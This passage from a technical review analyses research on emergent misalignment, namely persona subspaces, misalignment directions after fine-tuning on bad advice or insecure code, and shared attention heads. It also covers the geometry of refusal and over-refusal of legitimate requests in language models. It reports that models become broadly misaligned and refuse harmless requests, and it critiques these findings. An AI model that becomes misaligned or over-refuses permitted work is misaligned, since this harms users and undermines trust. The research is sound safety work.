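In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for this subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated an answer under a neutral system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation). It then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

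Nadaf averaged each difference over the answer's tokens and kept the four leading singular vectors for each of four domains, including code and sports. Nadaf used the same procedure to build comparison subspaces for writing style and topic, and also built an eight-dimensional core shared by the domains for each of the three contrasts.

| Comparison | Subspace overlap | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
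| Persona, between domains | 0.513 | 0.00078 |
| Style, between domains | 0.801 | 0.00078 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

The overlap between domains is 657 times the random baseline, but a uniform baseline is again too lenient, because even the persona and style cores, which are supposed to be different, overlap at more than 100 times chance. The persona-style overlap of 0.182 is a fairer reference for the between-domain overlap of 0.513. By that comparison, the persona subspaces are 2.8 times as similar to one another as persona is to style. This is still a clear difference, and it supports Nadaf's conclusion that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core.

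The style subspaces agree across domains even more closely than the persona subspaces do, so high agreement isn't specific to persona either. Style probably agrees so closely because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. Nadaf also reports that the persona core captures 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace, but the chance level for that figure is high. Four random four-dimensional subspaces would span 16 dimensions, and the best eight-dimensional core would capture half of each on average.

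### Preventing misalignment during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations on every pass. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table includes three other uses of the same subspace.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
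|---|---|---|
| Projecting it out of the activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with no projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Projecting it out of the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with no projection |
| Projecting it out of the activations after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment removed | −1.6% with a random subspace |
| Adding it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | 0% with a random vector of the same length |

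In the first result, no answer was misaligned in any of 83 groups of prompts, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Nadaf checked whether the projection had instead worked by damaging the model's normal assistant behaviour. The subspace overlapped with a known "assistant" direction, with an average cosine of 0.565, but misalignment stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf removed that overlap first. The random subspace is still a weak control, because it contains much less of the activations.

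However, complete prevention also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice that the training data taught. Its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required in advance that this score fall by no more than 5 points out of 100. Part of the fall is due to the scoring, because the narrow score comes from the same alignment scale as the main result, and anything that makes all answers better aligned must lower it.

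The projection's side effects matter because a misalignment rate of zero doesn't show what else the subspace contains. Suppose a model needs two things to become broadly misaligned: a harmful tendency, and a general ability to write as a character other than its usual one. Projecting out either one would reduce the rate to 0%, and so would projecting out both along with something unrelated. To tell these cases apart, we would need to test whether the model can still play a villain in a story, or learn a harmless new persona, under the same projection. Nadaf didn't run such tests on this model and says the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the capacity to represent a character at all.

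A related experiment makes the second possibility plausible. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by several misaligned models. This lowered the margin for misaligned answers, but also the margin for depicting a capable bad author on request, which fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With random directions constrained instead, the margin for depicting the author was 9.56. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the projection, because the weight directions differ from the persona subspace and Nadaf hasn't measured how the two relate.

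None of the four results is a behavioural share. The drop from 27.7% to zero came from a projection during training, which changes what the model learns, so it concerns how the behaviour forms. The 36% is closer to a behavioural share because it describes a finished model. However, its confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%, and the intervention set the component to zero instead of swapping it. The 45.4% exceeds the fine-tuned model's rate, but it depends on the dose. The second row used a setup that trained fewer of the weights than the first, so the two rows aren't exactly comparable.

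### Directions that depend on the training data

Nadaf's results also support convergence. Three models trained separately on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. But all three datasets consist of bad advice, and the comparison doesn't include insecure code. When Nadaf did train on insecure code, the original contrast with the educational version did not appear. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

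Li and colleagues compared advice with code directly. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models on several datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. They also rewrote some of the data in another format, for instance turning bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice. The table gives the cosines averaged over all layers and the activation shares calculated from them.

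| Model | Training sets | Cosine | Activation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 59% |
| Olmo-3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 21% |
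| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | 1% |

The 2025 finding holds for datasets in a conversational format but not for code. Format alone explains much of this difference, since the same medical advice gives a rather different direction when written as code. Changing the format also cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

The effects of interventions differed even more sharply. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, a 71% reduction. Projecting out the direction from the insecure-code model more than tripled the rate, to 15.28%, so treating that direction as universal would have made this model less safe.

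The increase can't come from removing part of the medical direction. The cosine between the two directions was between −0.10 and 0.02 at every layer, so the insecure-code direction contains at most 1% of the medical one. Projecting out the insecure-code direction must have removed something else, perhaps a component that is present on all prompts and normally restrains the model. Projecting out a control direction with similar variance would show whether this fine-tuned model is just easy to disturb.

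Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that these models have adopted a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were further from those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. They grouped the prompts and show the best layer for each setting, which probably strengthens the correlation. When they instead told four original models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, it was nearly the same for the instructed model (−0.66) as for the fine-tuned one (−0.65).

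These findings don't contradict Nadaf's projection result. A model could need a shared representation of reckless speakers to learn from bad advice, while fine-tuning on code moves its activations somewhere else. One could test this by projecting out Nadaf's subspace while training on insecure code, in a model where that training reliably causes broad misalignment.

Directions may diverge further when the training data are harmless in context. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on advice that was acceptable in its original context, such as keeping research data, but became harmful when the models applied it to users' private data. The misalignment directions from their three domains were nearly orthogonal. One direction may also not be enough to capture the misalignment from a single training set. *Activation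 Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that the misaligning effect of a fine-tuning difference levelled off only at about ten dimensions.

### The same attention heads in three models

Two models could have similar directions but produce them with different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that model's misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way for each fine-tuned model, and three heads were in the top five for all three models.

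If each top five were drawn at random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in all three. The draws aren't random, because some heads may respond strongly to any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, and ranking its heads the same way would show whether the shared heads are specific to misalignment.

They then ran the fine-tuned models with the outputs of their top five heads replaced by the original model's. This is a kind of component swap that uses heads instead of directions. The second column below shows the turn that five copied heads produced in the original model, divided by the turn that fine-tuning produced.

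| Training data | Share of the turn towards the misalignment direction | Misaligned answers, before and after replacement | Share of misaligned answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 22% | 38.9% → 22.9% | 41% |
| Financial | 48% | 50.7% → 12.5% | 75% |
| Extreme sports | 52% | 41.7% → 11.1% | 73% |

The last column is a behavioural share if the original model gives almost no misaligned answers to these questions. In all three models it is larger than the share of the turn. The two columns aren't fully comparable because they involve different prompts and opposite directions of copying. They still show that a group of heads can account for most of the behaviour while producing only half of the movement along the direction. Replacing random heads from the same layers left rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, so the medical effect is the least specific of the three. Each rate comes from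 144 answers to only nine questions.

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads between models and measured the margin between a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. The imported heads recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads, so they appear to be partly interchangeable. Again, all the training data were advice, and the medical model had written all the fixed answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that components converge as well as directions, but only for the kind of data on which the directions already agreed.

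### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. But models may decline a request because it is dangerous, calls for an ability they don't have, or is too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, they subtracted the average activation for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that the model ought to decline.

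In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to activation shares of 16% to 36%, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or abilities. With only 32 prompts on each side, independent sampling noise makes the directions look less alike. But most of the categories used the same harmless prompts, so noise in the average over those prompts entered all their directions and made them look more alike.

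Comparing directions at a fixed layer can also understate their similarity. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a cosine of about −0.01 between the English and Bashkir refusal directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir signal peaked at around layers 35 to 40, so part of the apparent difference was due to depth. Depth can't easily explain the low cosines between the medical advice and insecure code directions, because Li and colleagues found them at every layer.

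Joad and colleagues' directions differ geometrically, but steering towards refusal had similar effects along nearly all of them. The researchers chose 200 prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the steering strengths in the main comparison, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Steering made it refuse more of both kinds without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

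Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, so the results at weaker doses are more informative. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at those doses, although refusals unrelated to safety increased more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. It left the rates practically unchanged in Qwen-7B, at 50% and 47%, and raised them only to 65% and 70% in Llama-3-8B.

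The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Steering with the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

### Many directions, one control

A simple model shows how these findings fit together. Suppose each category's unit direction combines a shared part s with a part tᵢ of its own:

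uᵢ = √½ s + √½ tᵢ

where s and all the tᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between any two categories is then ½, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. If the refusal margin depends only on s, its gradient is g = cs for some number c, and adding αuᵢ changes the margin by

α(g·uᵢ) = αc√½

This is the same for every category. The individual parts tᵢ have no effect on whether the model refuses, but they can still affect the wording. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features recurred across categories, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few.

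With eleven such directions, the best single direction accounts for 6/11 of their total squared length, or 55%. Each of the other ten perpendicular components adds 4.5%, so it takes seven components to reach 80%. Refusal in the same model can therefore be correctly described as seven-dimensional based on the component count and one-dimensional based on steering.

Directions don't need a shared part to work equally well as controls. Eleven perpendicular directions can all have a cosine of 1/√11, or about 0.30, with the gradient, and steering along any of them then changes the margin by the same amount. So the fact that several directions work equally well doesn't show that they represent the same thing, or that the model uses all of them in its ordinary refusals.

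In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this picture for safety refusals. They built subspaces of one to five dimensions in two models and tested whether each could both increase and decrease refusal. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and more dimensions added little. In Qwen2.5-3B, several ways of constructing the direction worked about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference and uncentred PCA worked. Wang and colleagues don't list centred PCA among the effective methods there, which one might expect because centring removes the average difference.

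They also studied refusals of harmless requests, such as those caused by an instruction to refuse everything. Even with five dimensions, they couldn't reliably control these refusals. These refusals may have a more complicated structure, but the two experiments differed in more than the type of refusal. The safety directions came from contrasting prompts, while the general ones came from contrasting finished answers. In Qwen, larger subspaces also made some answers incoherent, and these counted as failures. Fitting both kinds of direction at the end of the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

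### Refusing too much

Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one, such as translating a sentence about a crime. Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared it with refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). Throughout the middle layers, activations for over-refused prompts needed more principal components to reach 80% of their variance than activations for refused harmful prompts did. Sample size probably doesn't explain the result, because the over-refusal set was smaller (48 prompts against 75) and a smaller set tends to need fewer components.

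This analysis measures all the variance among refused prompts, whether or not it relates to refusing. In the middle layers, the activations group mainly by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and over-refused prompts stay close to prompts for the same task that the model answered. Variation in tasks and wording could therefore raise the number of components without making over-refusal itself more complex.

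Maskey and colleagues' other measure is more direct. They computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the set a single direction could account for.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful-request refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% | 32.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% | 6.2 points |

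The order is the same in all three models, but the difference is large only in Llama. The cosine between the overall directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, so each direction accounts for 45% of the other's squared length in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe the over-refusal result as established in Llama and weaker in the other two models.

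Even in Llama, a more varied set of over-refusal directions is compatible with a single control. One of Joad and colleagues' eleven directions came from over-refusals, and steering along it raised refusal as much as steering along the safety directions did. But the control is too coarse to correct over-refusal on its own. Maskey and colleagues found that weakening the common direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, while a method that took the task into account did better. In the simple model, both kinds of refusal depend on s, so changing s affects both, and only the task-specific parts can separate them.

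Measuring a behavioural share for refusal would take component swaps between pairs of similar requests, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. Neither steering nor the number of components gives this share. Matching the pairs by task would matter particularly for over-refusal. Without matching, the activation difference would include differences between tasks, such as translating and summarising, and the share along any refusal direction would look too small.
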